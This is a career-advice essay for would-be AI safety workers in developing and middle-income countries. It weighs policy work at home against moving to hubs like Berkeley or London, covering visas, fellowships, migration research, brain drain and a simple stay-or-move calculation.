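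The national institutes also work together through what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Through joint testing, a junior employee in Seoul or Nairobi can work with people in other countries who could later recommend them. Such recommendations are especially useful to researchers whose institutes keep results secret, because without public work they have little else to show their next employer.

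### Local influence in the Philippines

The Philippines has no frontier lab, but in July 2026 a House of Representatives working group on the AI bill invited a local group, Safe AI Philippines, to speak. Safe AI Philippines proposed a national institute to audit AI and set standards, and legal protection for whistleblowers at companies that use AI. It also wanted the planned AI commission to prioritize diplomacy.

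Yanro Ferrer, who had completed the group's AI governance course, was working as a legislative researcher in the House. Ferrer reportedly introduced the phrase "catastrophic risks of AI" into the congressional record for the first time, through the measure HR 971. This account comes from an AI safety researcher in Tokyo who admires the group. If it is right, the result is impressive for a small training programme. Congressional records can confirm who spoke and what HR 971 contains, but only comparing successive drafts would show whether the group changed the AI bill.

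The bill's general direction suggests that its influence was limited. *Proposed AI bill gains momentum in Congress* (2026), a Philippine Star article published the day after the July meeting, reported that more of the bill's provisions were about building AI than about restricting it.

*AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines* (Ferrer, 2026) had already criticised Congress for trying to regulate an AI economy that the country doesn't have. It draws attention to outsourcing, such as call centres. The outsourcing industry employed 1.57 million people in 2023 and now faces direct displacement by AI. This argument is close to Leicht's advice, though Ferrer is better known for putting catastrophic risk on the record.

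In November, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. signed an executive order adopting a national framework for AI governance and creating a council of government agencies to coordinate it, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy* (2026). Advocates who had spent the year getting to know legislators now needed contacts in those agencies too.

### How policy work goes wrong

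The most obvious risk of working on a bill is that it may never pass. As of July 2026, none of the ambitious AI bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria had become law. Brazil's had been before the legislature for more than three years. Chile's lost momentum after a new government took office in March 2026, and South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April. Anyone hired to work on a bill should ask what the job will be if it fails to pass.

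Advocates for AI safety can also unintentionally speed up AI development. A Brazilian organiser who ran a talent programme for university students warned in 2023 that many developing countries see AI mainly as something they must catch up on. An official who hears a talk about powerful AI might decide to build it faster. Some of the people trained through such programmes also moved abroad and ended up making AI more capable.

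The organiser worried more about amateurs approaching officials too early. If the first meeting goes badly, officials may associate AI safety with unprepared people and turn to one of the many other groups that want their attention. The organiser thought most newcomers who wanted to influence policy straight away were making a mistake, and that they should first quietly train a small group of colleagues and ask experienced people for criticism. They should approach senior decision-makers only once they have a track record and some positive feedback from those people.

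The organiser admitted that this might be too slow, since whoever reaches officials first can frame the debate. That worry is stronger in 2026, when governments are already writing bills and setting up councils. But Safe AI Philippines trained people too, and one of its graduates was already working in the House. A newcomer could reasonably spend six months running a course for junior civil servants, then offer to write a two-page briefing for one of their managers. If the manager replies with a question, it is probably time to ask for a meeting.

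## Moving to London or the Bay Area, and what it costs

People doing policy work at home benefit from knowing the language and the ministries, but researchers often benefit from moving to a hub, at least for a while. Newcomers there can find supervision, references that employers trust, job offers and informal news. The news is more useful than it sounds, because people in Berkeley tend to hear which team is about to hire, or which promising idea another group has tried and dropped, long before anyone writes it down.

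In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked its alumni how the fellowship, usually in Berkeley or London, had helped them. Its analysis covers 106 of them, some of whom gave more than one answer:

- more research or technical skill: 32
- a stronger CV: 30
- professional connections: 24
- a reference from their mentor: 21
- one-to-one support from MATS staff: 13
- something else: 6

In its commentary, MATS puts connections and credentials ahead of skill, but skill is the most common single answer. The next three most common answers are all about becoming known and trusted, which fits how employers say they hire.

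Alumni chose whether to reply, and those with a job in the field were probably keener to reply than those who had gone back to their old job. The answers also don't show how much of the benefit came from the city and how much from the programme. Someone who rents a room in Berkeley without a fellowship would hear the news and make some connections, but would have no mentor to write a reference, and good supervisors are scarce in the hubs too.

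### Whether people do better work after moving

*Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021) followed about 2,200 people who won medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students, between 1981 and 2000. It recorded where the medallists were working in 2016 and counted their mathematics papers, weighted by citations. It compared migrants with those who stayed in their home country, adjusting for country, year and olympiad score.

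Medallists who had moved to the United States produced about five times as much as those who stayed, and those who had moved to the UK nearly three times as much. (The paper reports these differences as "four times more" and "around twice" because it subtracts one from each ratio.) About 0.8% of those who stayed had spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians, where an invitation to speak is prestigious. That share was roughly 5 percentage points higher for those who went to the US, but not clearly higher for those who went to the UK.

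These ratios almost certainly overstate the effect of moving. A score at 17 measures mathematical ability but not interest in a mathematical career, and a medallist who stayed home and became a banker counts as having produced nothing. Agarwal and colleagues also couldn't trace 45% of the medallists and assumed that they still lived in their home countries. People who are hard to find online have probably published little, so this assumption lowers the stayers' average.

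Research on inventors gives a much smaller number. Enrico Moretti (2021) used US patents filed between 1971 and 2007 to test whether inventors produce more in larger technology clusters. His main estimate was an elasticity of 0.0676, so an inventor in a cluster twice as large files about 5% more patents.

Even that 5% may not be an effect of the cluster. Wiebe (2026), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, a comment in the *American Economic Review*, found errors in both tests Moretti used to show causation. One test was supposed to follow inventors as they moved between cities, but it didn't use the change in cluster size that came with the move. The other was meant to use yearly changes within each city, but a coding error made it subtract one city's figures from another's. Once the errors are corrected, neither test shows a significant effect. Wiebe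 adds that the data may misclassify some moves, which could hide a real effect. Wiebe also reports, in *Moretti replication published in AER*, that the corrected figures show patents from larger clusters are of lower quality, judged by citations.

Some newer evidence favours clusters. *Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2026) finds that the arrival of top inventors has a causal effect on the patent output of inventors already there. That supports working near excellent people, which isn't quite the same as moving to a big cluster.

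Anyone can check a stranger's proof, but safety employers rely heavily on people they know, so distance probably hurts a safety researcher more than a mathematician. Moretti also compared only American cities, and moving from Nairobi to Berkeley is a far bigger change than moving from Denver to San Jose. But these studies measure what a person produces, not what they add beyond the next-best hire, so the ratios from mathematics don't show how much good a particular job would do. Moving to a hub probably helps, though by far less than a factor of five, and it helps most when the person lacks a supervisor or a trusted reference.

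### Visas, rent and family

An American employer that wants to hire a foreign professional often applies for an H-1B visa. In September 2025 President Trump announced a $100,000 fee for new applications. It applied only to workers outside the United States, according to Stony Brook University's *USCIS Update* (2025), so an employer could hire a foreign student from Berkeley without paying it, but not an engineer from Accra. The fee has had a confusing year since:

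- On 8 June 2026 a federal judge voided it in a case that 20 states had brought, as CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026) reports.
- On 24 July an appeals court refused to keep it in force during the government's appeal. From then on the fee was not in effect, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *$100K H-1B Fee No Longer in Effect at This Time* (2026).
- In August the government tried another route. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes charging $103,265 for every application that counts towards the annual cap on H-1B visas, with no exception for people already in the country.
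- In September Trump renewed the original order even though the courts were blocking it, according to Anderson (2026), in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*.

A company like Anthropic can afford the proposed six-figure fee for an H-1B visa, but a nonprofit with eight staff may prefer somebody who already has the right to work in the US. The fee wouldn't apply to universities and some research nonprofits, because they are exempt from the annual H-1B cap. The O-1, a visa for people with an exceptional record, is an alternative to the H-1B, though few newcomers have the publications or awards for it. The rules could change between the interview and the start date, so an applicant should check them again before accepting an offer.

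Britain is easier to move to for people with a strong record. Its Global Talent visa requires a major prize or an endorsement from an approved body, but no job offer, and holders can change employers freely. Most others need an employer to sponsor them. The British government also charges migrants for the health service, mostly in advance. At the 2025 rate of £1,035 a year, a couple with five-year visas would have paid £10,350 before either started work.

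Rent takes much of the higher pay. At an assumed $3,000 a month, a one-bedroom flat in San Francisco would take a third to nearly half of an entry-level researcher's pre-tax salary. Money may stop more people than visas do. Agarwal and colleagues surveyed 610 former olympiad contestants in 2019 and found that 66% of those from developing countries wanted to study in the US, while 25% did. Among contestants from developing countries, 57% called tuition or living costs a very important reason for not applying there. For the immigration climate, 11% to 15% of contestants said the same. These were teenagers choosing a university, years before the $100,000 visa fee, so the balance may be different for a 30-year-old today.

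The partner's right to work can determine whether a couple moves. The husband or wife of an H-1B holder usually can't take a job until the couple is well into applying for permanent residence, but the partner of a Global Talent holder can work from the start. Studies of inventors don't account for parents who need care or children about to sit national exams, but both are good reasons to stay.

US federal agencies mostly hire citizens. The British civil service opens many posts to Irish and Commonwealth citizens who have the right to work in the UK, so a Kenyan or an Indian may be able to apply for a post at the UK AI Security Institute that is closed to a Brazilian. Security clearance can still be an obstacle, since it often requires several years of residence in Britain.

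### A fellowship as a trial

A fellowship lets someone test most of this before moving permanently. For June to August 2026, MATS paid a $15,000 stipend for 12 weeks and covered housing, meals and travel. It accepts all nationalities, and about half of its fellows are international. About 75% of fellows go on to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which gives them longer to show that they can work alone. GovAI's summer 2027 fellowships are the nearest equivalent for governance. Terms change between rounds, and fellows still need permission to enter the country, so it helps to ask which visa the programme uses.

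The difficulty is getting into MATS. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and about 120, or roughly one in 18, received offers. MATS used a language model to screen out weak applications and score the rest, and about 600 people then applied to particular mentors.

MATS based half of an applicant's score for empirical research on research skills, 35% on technical skills and 15% on soft skills. It multiplied the research part by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to their chosen mentors, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant with otherwise perfect marks but a distant background would score 80 out of 100. An applicant abroad could recover most of the missing 20 points with a small project at home on a question close to a mentor's work, for less than the price of a flight to San Francisco.

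Fellows should use the three months to find out what they can't learn from Lagos or Lima, such as whether any team would hire them, which visa it would use and whether their supervisor would write a strong reference. A fellow who goes home with a good reference and a supervisor willing to keep talking has most of what the MATS alumni valued.

### What the home country loses and gains

In a country with three people working on AI safety, one departure removes a third of the field. Middle powers can't do much to prevent this with pay, because their AI safety institutes' budgets can't match salaries at frontier labs, where experienced researchers earn several hundred thousand dollars a year. With 30 staff, an average institute has about $330,000 per person for everything, including computing.

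*Brain drain or brain gain?* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Science*, puts emigration rates for highly skilled people at 10% to 50% in many lower-income and smaller countries. VoxDev's *International migration* reports that 91% of Ethiopian-born PhD holders have emigrated, as have a third of the doctors who trained in Ghana.

But the review also collects evidence that countries gain from emigration. The chance of a job abroad encourages people to study, and many of them never leave, so a country can end up with more educated workers than it would otherwise have. Migrants also send money home, create trade links and pass on knowledge, according to the University of Michigan's *Brain drain or brain gain?* (2025). Batista's LISER policy brief, *Brain drain or brain gain* (2025), adds that skilled emigrants pass on political and social norms that can strengthen institutions.

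The effect on education probably doesn't carry over well to AI safety. A hospital system abroad can hire thousands of nurses, which is enough to change what teenagers study. AI safety is too small a field for that. A student in Accra who learns machine learning hoping to join it but stays in Ghana will most likely work for a bank or a phone company.

Contacts may matter more in AI safety than in other fields. A Nigerian researcher in London who knows an engineer in Lagos can supervise a small project and then recommend the engineer to a colleague. Someone who returns to a ministry after three years of testing models brings back experience that the ministry couldn't have bought. Neither happens automatically, so an emigrant who wants to help could start by promising to supervise one person at home each year.

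The Brazilian organiser worried about emigrants who had been convinced by the arguments for AI safety, gone abroad for fellowships, and then taken lab jobs in capabilities research, which makes models more powerful. The evidence is anecdotal, and the organiser conceded that the line between safety and capabilities is often unclear. But these cases made the organiser more doubtful about recruiting people at all.

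The organiser also thought that the most talented people would get opportunities abroad anyway. If so, a training programme in São Paulo deserves less credit for their careers and less blame for their departure. People who move should decide in advance which lab jobs they would refuse. Refusing is harder after the move, because an H-1B holder who leaves a job generally has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country.

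### Staying and moving in numbers

A small calculation shows how these considerations trade off. All the numbers in it are invented.

An engineer in Nairobi has a job that adds 0.8 units of useful work a year. A job in a hub would add $m$ units a year beyond what the next-best hire would have done. Applying takes a year, during which the engineer is unpaid and does no other useful work. The chance of an offer is $p$, and without one the engineer goes back to the old job. The comparison covers $H$ years, including the year of applying.

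Staying adds $0.8H$ units. Trying to move adds, on average,

$$(H-1)\,[\,pm + (1-p)\times 0.8\,]$$

If $m$ is above 0.8, trying to move is better when

$$p > \frac{0.8}{(H-1)(m-0.8)}$$

The fraction divides the work lost during the year of applying by the extra work a successful move would bring over the remaining years. Moving is the better choice when the chance of an offer is above the figure in the table.

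| Hub job adds per year ($m$) | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | never | 50% | 22% |
| 1.6 | 50% | 25% | 11% |
| 2.4 | 25% | 13% | 6% |

With $m = 1.6$, the hub job is twice as useful as the home job, and the engineer needs a 25% chance of an offer over five years or a 50% chance over three. Only the ratio of the two jobs' usefulness matters, so there is no need to define a "unit".

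The required chance of an offer is high mainly because the engineer loses a year of work to applying. If the engineer can apply in the evenings without losing any working time, applying is better than staying whenever $m$ is above 0.8, however small the chance of an offer. Over five years with $m = 1.6$, applying full-time for three months instead of a year lowers the required chance from 25% to about 5%. So people should keep their jobs while they apply if they can.

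The engineer largely chooses how much time to spend applying, and a few applications and some blunt feedback will give a rough idea of $p$. The value of the home job is a guess, and $m$ is a rougher one, because it depends on a runner-up the engineer will never meet. The engineer can ask the employer what it would do if they turned the job down. If it would leave the post empty, $m$ is high.

$H$ is a guess about both the future of the work and the engineer's plans. Demand for junior technical work is expected to fall, so the three-year column is realistic for a junior research engineer. A senior engineer could reasonably use ten years.

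The calculation leaves out savings, family and any effect on Kenya beyond the engineer's own work. It also assumes that the old job will still be available if the attempt fails. A ministry may fill the post within weeks, so an engineer who has to stop work to apply should ask for unpaid leave before resigning.
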